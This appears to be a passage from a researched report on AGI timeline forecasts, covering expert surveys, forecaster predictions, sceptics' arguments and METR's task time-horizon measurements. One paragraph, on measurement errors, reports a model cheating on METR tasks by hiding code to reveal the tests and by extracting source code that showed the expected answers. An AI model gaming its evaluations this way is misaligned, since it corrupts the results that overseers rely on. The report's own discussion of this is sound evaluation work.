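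The 2047 date comes from combining the respondents' forecasts, not from the middle researcher's answer. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, then combined the curves into one. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps require judgement calls. Suppose three researchers give HLMI a 20%, a 40% and a 90% chance of arriving by a certain year. An analyst who averages these gets 50% and will report that year as the group's date, while one who takes the median gets 40% and will report a later year.

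### Metaculus and Samotsvety

Metaculus forecasts have moved much further. In 2020 the median forecast put AGI fifty years away. By 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, the median was 2040, according to a post by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute. 80,000 Hours reports that it then fell to about 2031 by early 2025 and rose to 2033 by February 2026, when forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029.

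The rise shows that forecasts don't always move earlier. The AI Futures Project also moved its dates later that winter. But the fall before the rise was so large that the forecasters must have been badly wrong either at its start or at its end. People who choose to forecast AGI on a public site are also unusually interested in AI, which may make them expect more from it.

On average, Samotsvety's members gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2026, a 50% chance by 2041 and a 90% chance by 2164. Their answers varied a good deal, and the team gave an 80% range of 2030 to 2053 for the year by which AGI is 50% likely. The team seems to have calculated its ranges by assuming that the members' answers followed a bell curve. This works badly for the 90% date, whose 95% range starts in 2008, fifteen years before the forecast.

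The forecast is now almost four years old. If no system meets the definition by the end of 2026, the 10% chance that the team gave to the period up to then has to be spread over later years. That alone would move the median from 2041 to about 2044. A great deal else has happened since the forecast, so neither date is a good guide to what the members think today. Eli Lifland, who was one of Samotsvety's leaders, now forecasts with the AI Futures Project and gives much earlier dates.

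A looser definition of AGI can produce a much earlier date. From 1 to 9 October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said such AI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The median answer is therefore around 2029 to 2031.

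The poll is small, and its answers are somewhat inconsistent. Only 19.4% of respondents said current methods were enough to reach AGI, fewer than said AGI was already here.

### Why one survey gave two dates 69 years apart

Taken literally, the 2023 responses put full automation of labour after HLMI, although it should be possible by the time HLMI arrives at the latest. Portfolio reports that the gap between the two dates was about a century in 2022 and had narrowed to 56 years by December 2024, when the survey team still found its size unclear.

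One possible reason is that respondents read "could be automated" as "will be automated", and so considered laws and trade unions as well as technology. The survey asked only when occupations would become fully automatable, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes full automation as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". If specialists reviewing the field read the question this way, respondents answering quickly could easily have done so too.

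Respondents may also think differently about jobs than about tasks. "Every task" is abstract, while "every occupation" makes people think of a surgeon or a teacher and reasons a machine could not replace one. The answers about AI researchers support this explanation. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033 and a 10% chance by 2043, according to 80,000 Hours. Yet the survey's forecast for HLMI, which would have to include AI research, was a 25% chance by the early 2030s.

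It is hard to say which of these answers to trust. The respondents know AI research better than any other job, so their caution about it may reflect real knowledge of what AI cannot do. But people may also overrate how hard their own work is to automate. This is one of the more damaging contradictions in the 2023 results, which Mowshowitz's *AI Impacts Survey* introduces under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

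Answers also depend on whether respondents are asked for a year or a probability. The two forms should produce matching answers, since a person who names 2060 as the year by which AGI is 50% likely should also put the chance of AGI by 2060 at 50%.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI's arrival in two ways in a 2022 tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, though only some of them answered each question. When asked for the year in which an AI would meet four conditions similar to those on Metaculus, the median superforecaster said 2060 and the median expert said 2046. The institute also asked how likely the philosopher Nick Bostrom was to affirm by a given year that AGI exists. Superforecasters said 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. Linear interpolation between these figures gives 50% in about 2077, 17 years after the superforecasters' direct answer. The same calculation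 gives about 2056 for the experts, ten years after their direct answer.

The form of the question plausibly explains some of the gap, though perhaps not all of it, since the events being forecast also differ. Someone asked to name a year starts by imagining that AGI arrives, while someone asked for a probability can start from the thought that it might not.

A survey after the tournament gives cleaner evidence because it asked about the same event in two ways. The institute asked for the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defining this as a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous peak. It also asked for the chance of such growth by 2100, without mentioning AI. The median superforecaster gave 3.8% for 2070 and 3% for 2100, while the median expert gave 16% and 10%. An event cannot be less likely by 2100 than by 2070, so at least some respondents contradicted themselves.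 Perhaps the words "transformative AI" made rapid growth easier to imagine.

### How much weight these dates deserve

These groups have advantages over the people who predict the earliest dates. They include many people whose income does not depend on one company's reputation, and the economists among them have reason to think about costs and adoption as well as benchmarks. Superforecasters have also predicted some things well. Their date on the panel is within three years of the experts' date, whereas in the 2022 tournament it was 14 years later. The definitions and participants changed in between, but superforecasters seem to have become considerably less sceptical.

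Nobody has a tested record of forecasting a technology decades ahead. Samotsvety warns that its record comes mostly from questions settled within twelve months. A forecaster who is excellent at predicting an election next spring may have no special insight into 2050.

The researcher surveys have a different weakness because most people invited to take them do not reply. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the December 2024 survey and received 2,052 responses, of which it analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. With a 10% response rate, even if half of those who replied expected HLMI by 2042, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

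Such extremes are unlikely. Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues checked the 2023 survey for this kind of bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. Grace also argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underrate the method, partly because AI Impacts used to describe it too briefly. But even with similar response rates across groups, people within each group who find AGI interesting may have been more willing to answer, which would probably make the dates too early.

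A known gap in the AI Impacts sample probably biases its forecasts in the other direction, toward later dates. AI Impacts finds its respondents through papers at six academic venues, where the leading AI companies now publish less. The sample therefore probably has too few people who can see unreleased models, and many of those people may well expect AGI sooner, as their employers do.

These sources are also slow to reflect change. The newest AI Impacts answers were 21 months old when they were published. The panel publishes faster, but its members do not change their minds much. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer on a ten-level scale, and the experts' average rose by only 0.2. That stability could be reasonable, but on at least one measure AI was advancing faster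 than the panel expected. In the spring survey, the median expert predicted that AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of the year. METR credited a model with 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

The panel also gave its dates before METR's report on Anthropic appeared on 5 November. The Forecasting Research Institute's next round of questions, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), ran from 19 May to 10 June and dealt with risks. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, changed its forecast within five days of METR's report.

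Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so a panel would have had some excuse for waiting. But the panel's 2050 date cannot count as a considered rejection of METR's findings.

Definitions explain part of the gap between 2027 and 2050, since a Superhuman AI Researcher can be much narrower than AGI in the panel's sense, but they don't explain all of it. A panellist who thought such a researcher would more likely than not exist by the end of 2027, but gave AGI only a 20% chance by 2039, would have to put the chance of AGI following the researcher within twelve years below 40%.

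Someone could believe that if they expected a long political slowdown, or thought that skill at AI research would be slow to carry over to law or medicine. A simpler explanation is that most panellists did not expect the automated researcher nearly that soon. In the spring, their median expert expected AI to take until 2030 to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time.

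## The view that present methods will not produce AGI soon

People who expect AGI later than AI companies predict have several reasons to think present methods will fall short. Language models may lack abilities that more training cannot give them, or developers may run short of chips and data. Businesses may also take decades to make use of what researchers invent. These arguments are independent, and some are compatible with AGI by 2030.

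### Doubting the direction or only the speed

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026), the philosopher Dan Williams divides what he calls the "superintelligence perspective" into three predictions: AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, the result will soon far exceed people at almost everything, and the world will change radically shortly afterwards. He points out that someone can accept the direction of all three but reject their speed and scale. Such a person expects AI to take over research gradually, to become superhuman in some things long before others, and to change the economy over decades.

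Williams leans towards this view. He reasons that extraordinary events are rare, so predicting the largest and fastest transformation in history requires very good evidence. But he knows of no conclusive argument against the prediction, and he thinks even the best arguments against it do not show that its direction is wrong. He is dismissive of sceptics who deny that AI can do things it already does, or who declare that progress in deep learning is about to stall.

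Doubt about speed is also vague unless it comes with a date. Someone who thinks the AI Futures Project forecasts AGI too early could expect it in 2032 or in 2060.

### Abilities that AI still lacks

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, expects AI to keep advancing, but not through language models. In Seoul in October 2026 he said the next breakthrough would come from world models, which learn to predict what happens in the physical world and what their own actions will do, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). A language model learns to predict the next word, which LeCun thinks works well for code and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but badly for most of reality. As evidence, he points out that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, while no company has a car that can drive itself anywhere in any conditions. He also has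 a commercial interest in the question, because he left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026).

In late November LeCun backed this up with a calculation, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* sets out. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (roughly, words) of about three bytes each, which he rounds to 100 terabytes. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in its first four years, and its optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second:

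16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 MB ≈ 115 terabytes

A four-year-old has taken in about as much data through their eyes as a large language model gets from nearly all the public text on the internet. Yann LeCun concludes from this comparison that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The arithmetic is right, but it compares quantities of data, and much of what a child sees is almost identical to what the child saw a second earlier. Children who are blind from birth also grow up with normal intelligence. The conclusion applies only to training on text, but the leading developers also train their models on images and through long practice at tasks.

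LeCun's concession about code and mathematics may matter more than the calculation, because the forecasters with the earliest dates expect AI to automate AI research first, and that work is largely code and mathematics. His driving example is strong evidence that high-level machine intelligence, which includes physical work, will not arrive soon, but it is much weaker evidence against an Automated Coder.

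Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, thinks neural networks need help from symbolic AI, meaning explicit rules that people write as ordinary computer code. He says companies have been adding such code around their models since late 2023 but don't like to admit it. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the more than 500,000 lines of code that surround the model in its programming assistant, Claude Code. According to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), researchers at two universities estimated that 98.4% of this code was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out.

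Counting lines of code is a poor way to judge which part matters more, because all that code would be useless without the model. Even if Marcus is right that the combination is what works, his point is about design and gives no particular reason to expect AGI late, since companies are already building the hybrids he recommended.

Hassabis also counts continual learning and memory among the missing abilities, yet he expects AGI in two to three years. Tom's Guide attributes his growing confidence partly to progress with agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. He has also acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the subject seriously, which is a reason to discount his tone somewhat. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has pointed to the lack of continual learning too. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether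 researchers can add the missing abilities to present systems or must start again with a different kind.

The usual reply is that deep learning has overcome such limits before. *The case for AGI by 2030*, by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, argues that many supposed limitations lasted only a couple of years, and notes that even LeCun expected AGI in "several years" at the time. This is a reasonable warning to sceptics, but past successes don't show that continual learning is the same kind of problem.

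A system that became much better at a particular job over several weeks, without engineers retraining it, would refute the claim that present methods cannot provide continual learning. Williams's list of AI achievements in 2026 contains no such example. It consists mainly of mathematical proofs and thousands of newly found software vulnerabilities.

### How long it might take to fix unreliability

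Marcus also objects that AI makes too many mistakes to be worth what it costs. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, has a simple model of why long tasks go wrong. He assumes that an AI has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of work, measured by how long a person would need. If it succeeds half the time on tasks of length *h*, its chance of success on a task of length *t* is

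P(success) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

On Ord's assumption, an AI with a 50% time horizon of 70 minutes can manage tasks of only about one minute at 99% reliability. A reader, Basil Halperin, put this example to Ord in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026). It makes present systems look far from dependable. By May 2026 METR had estimated one model's time horizon at 3.1 hours for 80% reliability, which on the same assumption corresponds to about eight minutes at 99%.

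The same model implies that all the horizons grow together. Going from eight minutes to an eight-hour working day takes just under six doublings. Williams puts the doubling time since 2024 at three to four months. If that pace continued, AI would be doing a day's work at 99% reliability between late 2027 and spring 2028. Anyone who thinks unreliability will delay AGI by decades has to explain why the growth would stop.

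The dates are rough. Gus Hamilton extended Ord's analysis and found that the chance of failure falls as a task goes on, and his estimates of the 99% horizon differ from METR's by a factor of 20. But a 20-fold error would move the date by only 13 to 17 months. The bigger weakness is that the tasks involve software, where a program can often check the result.

### GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores

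The ARC-AGI benchmarks are meant to test whether AI can handle problems unlike those it has seen. François Chollet, who created them, argues that language models recombine what they know and struggle when a task requires real abstraction. In 2024 he said that the industry's focus on these models had set AGI back by five to ten years (Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*).

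When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, no leading model scored above 1%. In September the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with two different harnesses and published scores of 62.7% and 99.9%. A harness is the software that passes the problem to the model, carries out its moves and controls what information the model gets back.

The foundation's standard harness is the same for every company's model, so 62.7% is the figure to use when comparing Astra with its rivals. OpenAI led with 99.9%, which came from a harness with features OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in context during a long problem. That figure fairly measures what Astra can do with software made for it.

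The gap gives Marcus some support, since changing the software around the model made a difference of 37 points. It also suggests that engineers can compensate for some of the model's memory weaknesses with external software. But even the lower score is strong evidence against the view that language models could make no headway on unfamiliar problems, because it represents a rise of more than 60 points in six months. Neither score can show whether Astra would learn a job over several months, since nothing in the test lasts that long.

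Chollet's definition of AGI requires inventions and technological breakthroughs, and Voss says no model had met it by September. Two months later, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Others have since verified the proof. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to cut the computer-checkable version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

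Ord had argued in July that mathematics requires more than proofs. Somebody must also choose the questions and invent new concepts, as Claude Shannon did when he founded information theory, and AI had not shown that it could do this. Mathematicians posed the Riemann hypothesis long before AI existed, so the proof does not refute Ord unless it contains ideas that open up new fields. A few weeks is too short to tell whether it does. The proof does rule out the more skeptical view that AI can solve only problems similar to ones people have already solved.

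### Why Ord expects progress to slow from 2027

Ord doubts the speed of AI progress more than its direction. In July 2026 he gave 2038 as his median for transformative AI. He defines this as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the pace of science. According to Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), his 80% range runs from about three years to more than a hundred, and he would not rule out transformative AI arriving in nine months.

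He begins with how little developers get for each increase in computing power. The error a language model makes in predicting text falls with the computation used to train it roughly as

error ∝ computation^(−0.05)

Halving the error therefore takes 20 doublings of computation, or about a million times as much. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that developers had managed this once but would find it very hard to do again. OpenAI has reported that its computing power triples every year. At that rate, another millionfold increase would take nearly 13 years, and if computing power only doubled each year, it would take 20.

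Small reductions in error have come with large gains in skill, so this alone does not show that AI will stop improving in practice. Ord is neutral on whether the formula will continue to hold, but he claims that adding chips will bring fewer useful abilities than it used to.

Developers have already turned to two other ways of using extra computation, giving models much more reinforcement learning and letting them think longer before answering. Ord estimates that a model learns between a thousand and a million times less information per hour from reinforcement learning than from ordinary training on text. Longer thinking accounted for more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, and companies cannot repeat that increase until manufacturers produce many more chips.

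The chips themselves may improve more slowly. Tim Dettmers, who studies the efficiency of AI hardware, predicted in December 2025 that progress would stall by 2027. According to Voss, Dettmers calculated that one generation of Nvidia chips tripled performance using 1.7 times the power, while the next gave 2.5 times the performance, again using 1.7 times the power, but with twice the chip area. Performance per unit of power thus rose by about 76% and then by 47%.

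Money may also run out. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) cites a report that Anthropic spent $10 billion developing its Claude 5.5 models. Two more tenfold increases would bring the cost of a family of models to $1 trillion.

Reinforcement learning is also difficult to apply to tasks whose results are hard to check, a problem Patel raised with Amodei. Ord gives the example of an AI that would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés before it learned to run a profitable one. He thinks this difficulty has also made benchmarks less representative, because companies train hardest on the abilities that are easiest to test.

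In February Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+" and perhaps a little in 2026. Companies could still increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it used as much computation as training on text, and then tenfold again. He guessed that added computing power would contribute about half as much to progress as it had since 2020. A reader asked whether this contribution would halve again with each new generation of models, and he answered that the dynamics were too complicated for a constant factor. He also acknowledged that researchers might find a new way to turn computation into ability, as they had before.

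Fast progress through 2027 and 2028 would refute Ord's forecast. Progress in 2026 alone could not, but the small slowdown he had thought likely this year did not appear. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. This fits Ord's view that research would come to matter more relative to computing power, but it counts against his dates, because if AI can do the research, progress overall need not slow when chips contribute less.

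Longer time horizons would be weaker evidence against him, since he predicted that they might keep growing only because companies used more computation on each attempt. A better test would be the figures OpenAI released in November on how well its successive models predict text. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI asked its rivals to publish theirs too. If they did, outsiders could check directly whether ordinary training is yielding smaller gains.

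### What 76% of researchers doubted

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of AI researchers, published the survey that sceptics cite most often. According to Landymore's *Tip the Scales*, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up" current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI.

The question didn't specify a date, so a respondent who expected AGI in 2028 after one new idea and another who expected it in 2100 could both have answered "unlikely". The question was only about scaling up current approaches, and it covered all of them, although the headline of The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* mentions only language models.

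News reports usually attribute the 76% to 475 researchers, but that is the number who took part in the whole survey. Participants in AAAI (2025) chose which topics to answer questions on, and about 55% chose reasoning while 31% chose AI with a physical body. If AGI also drew only 31%, the 76% would be a share of about 147 people. Two-thirds of all participants worked mainly in universities and about a fifth were students, so most had no access to unreleased models.

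Their answers on reasoning help explain the doubt. About 62% of those who took that part of the survey thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic AI. This is close to Marcus's position, so many respondents may have expected AGI to need a different mix of methods without thinking it impossible or even distant. The report itself also listed long-term planning, continual learning and lasting memory among the things AI lacked.

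Building AGI by enlarging the systems of early 2025 and adding nothing new would prove the 76% wrong, but nobody has run that experiment. Companies have enlarged their models while also changing the training and the software harness around them, so it is unclear how much of the progress seen in 2026 came from size alone. Many of the results would have surprised people a few years earlier. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it achieved one that July. Yet fewer than a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought current methods were enough for AGI. That poll and the survey that produced the 76% differed in their respondents and questions, but there is no sign that a year and a half of record results has changed the field's view.

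### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, make a different argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and diffusion, in which people and organisations change how they work to use those products. Electricity took decades to spread because factories had to reorganise around it, and they expect AI to be similar. A hospital, for example, cannot rely on a new system as soon as a laboratory shows that it works.

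Ord describes another source of delay, which is the time an AI would need to learn a senior job. He compares a newly trained superintelligent AI to an exceptionally bright graduate, who might be the best applicant for an entry-level job anywhere but would not be ready to run Apple. Running Apple takes knowledge of the company, the trust of its people, and perhaps the experience of having worked through a business cycle. He estimates that reaching a senior level would take between six months and 20 years, depending on the job. An AI that became superintelligent in 2028 might therefore become a good chief executive as early as 2029 or as late as 2048.

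Neither argument is a reason to expect an Automated Coder later, because a company could build one and use it internally. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires a system to be on sale, but doesn't require that many people have bought it. Someone can therefore agree entirely with Narayanan and Kapoor about diffusion and still expect AGI in 2027.

Slow adoption could delay AGI itself if AI has to learn some abilities by doing real jobs. Ord accepts that many copies of an AI could pool what they learn and that simulations could replace some experience, but no number of copies can learn from events that haven't happened yet. Developers can avoid part of the problem by using AI for their own research, which needs no outside customer's permission. That might be enough to produce a superhuman researcher but would help much less in producing a good hospital manager.

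If a regulated profession such as medicine or auditing handed most of its work to AI within a year or two of AI becoming able to do it, that would be evidence against slow adoption. Nothing that fast has happened in 2026. Williams describes AI as perhaps the fastest-growing industry in history, which shows that organisations can buy a new technology very quickly. But Marcus points to studies in which buyers see little return on their spending. If those studies are representative, slow adoption could also delay AGI less directly, because investors who never see a profit will eventually stop paying for larger models.

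## Can test results be extrapolated to real work?

Forecasters who expect AGI soon and sceptics often argue from the same chart, METR's record of how long a task AI can complete. The lengths have grown so steadily that it is easy to extend the trend to tasks that take a month or a year. Whether the result applies to real jobs depends on how METR measures the lengths and how closely its tasks resemble paid work.

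### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on tasks they are asked to complete as fast as they can. According to METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.

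METR then gives the tasks to an AI model, which makes six attempts at each, and a program scores them. Models tend to succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a falling curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*]

where *t* is the time the task takes a person and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon, the measure that Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes 80%, which works out at *h* × 0.25^(1/*b*).

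If *b* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, but the gap can be much wider. METR at first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those estimates imply a *b* of about 0.6.

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can succeed every time at some two-hour tasks and fail every time at others. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them, and AI is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it can do.

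### The series up to November 2026

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
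| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (added to chart) | 16 hours or more | Too uncertain to use |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | See below |

The first five values are from January 2026, when METR (2026) recalculated them with a larger set of tasks. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, so its current values differ somewhat.

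The last row comes from press coverage of METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the claim that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's headline figures are normally for a 50% success rate, so this one probably is too.

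The doubling time depends on the start date of the trend line and on the tasks used. In January METR got 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With its older set of tasks, the figure since 2023 was 165 days. Switching to the new set raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

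### Why the highest values are the least reliable

To find where a model starts to fail, METR needs enough tasks that are too hard for it. In January, only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the lengths of the other 26. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the results gave only a loose upper bound on its score. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's David Rein stresses that METR really means it when it calls the measurement "extremely noisy".

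The November update added much longer tasks, which should help, but their lengths are again estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Timing three people on ten month-long tasks each would take about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work.

Cheating causes a different kind of error. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model tried to cheat more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face, and in another it extracted source code that showed the expected answer. Counting such attempts as successes makes the horizon too long, but counting them as failures may make it too short,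 because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly.

### From three hours to a month

Suppose we want to know when AI will succeed four times out of five at tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. The best starting point is the 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes that METR gave Mythos Preview in May 2026, since the week reported for Astra is probably a 50% figure. The number of doublings needed is

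log₂(167 / 3.1) ≈ 5.75

With a doubling every four months, that takes 23 months and gives a date of April 2028. With a doubling every seven months, the rate since 2019, it takes a little over 40 months and gives September 2029. The November update's doubling time of 3.6 months would give the end of January 2028.

A tenfold error in the starting value would add 3.3 doublings and move the projected date only from April 2028 to May 2029. The later version of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), argues that even with an error that large, in under a decade AI would be doing a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. The doubling time has a larger effect because it applies to every doubling.

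The calculation assumes that the trend will hold. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January figures, doubts this. It puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and expects the slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing power. This is close to Ord's argument. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the rate given in press reports of METR's November update, so the slowdown has not shown up yet. But a trend line fitted to several years of models would barely change because of a slowdown that began last summer.

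METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR does not try to fit an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing and because small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. An exponential is a sensible way to describe past progress, but its good fit does not rule out an S-curve, because the early part of an S-curve also looks exponential.

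Each doubling may also not be equally hard. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that every measure of AI ability has this problem, because none has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. Going from one hour to two may require quite different improvements from going from 100 hours to 200. Kokotajlo expects the later doublings to come faster, but they could come more slowly if long projects depend on abilities that short ones barely test.

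### A month-long task and a month on the job

The extrapolation also assumes that a month-long test task is a fair substitute for a month of someone's job, an assumption METR itself warns against. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a score that a program can calculate, while most jobs involve other people and results that are hard to score. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, not someone who already knows the project. It also found that AI performed substantially worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

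Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes further and argues that the results are almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. It points out that the tasks rarely involve penalties for mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource, and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. The objection about the people is weaker than it looks. If they were all twice as slow as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, and correcting this would delay the predicted date by one doubling time without changing the growth rate. Errors that grew with the length of the task would be a more serious problem, and METR's may well do so, because many of the long tasks have never been timed.

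Marcus's main objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written in May, is that 50% success is a low bar for reliability. He also wrote that the chart covers only software, and that a software engineer's real job may involve overseeing projects for months or years. The 80% figures partly address the reliability objection, but not the other two.

In one respect, though, many jobs need less than a month-long horizon. METR counts work as one task only if it can't easily be split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. An accountant's month may consist largely of separate tasks that each take half a day or less. AI with a half-day horizon might do most of them, if it had the necessary information about the client and someone could check the results.

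The November update tested judgment more directly. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to spread slowly through the economy, welcomed the more creative tests and said the results did not surprise him.

These failures suggest that AI's research taste is still poor, even if AI is improving quickly at tasks that are easy to check. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but warned that the acceleration might not be general. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's report from inside Anthropic has a similar limitation because it relies on an index of easily verified tasks.

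### Naam's figures from inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technology writer and investor Ramez Naam argues that data from real research now contradicts the extrapolation. He uses figures from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on how often AI succeeds at tasks their researchers give it, and calculates an 80% horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for failures of the AI's tools.

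He compares these figures with what METR's tests would probably show for current models. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five-point increase on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so he can estimate a model's horizon from its score. The estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the real-work horizons at those companies.

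Naam accepts that some gap was to be expected, because an expert who knows a project can be up to ten times as fast as the people METR times. If that accounts for a factor of ten, the remaining gap is only about three- or fourfold. The comparison also relies on predicted horizons. METR measured a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, which is about twelve times OpenAI's 16 minutes. (Naam gives four hours for that model, which makes the gap fifteenfold.) The larger gap based on predicted horizons may still be right, since OpenAI's researchers were using newer models by October.

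Here is how the choice of starting point affects the date at which AI can do month-long tasks:

| Starting point | Doublings needed | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra in METR's tests: about 40 hours, probably at 50% | 2.1 | May 2027 | November 2027 |
| Mythos Preview in METR's tests: 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% | 5.75 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| OpenAI's own research: 16 minutes at 80%, on Naam's estimate | 9.3 | November 2029 | March 2032 |

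If real-work horizons grow as fast as METR's, Naam's lower starting point delays the date by about two years. His more important claim is that they grow more slowly. He says OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the original *AI 2027* scenario would predict, and that the gap is therefore widening.

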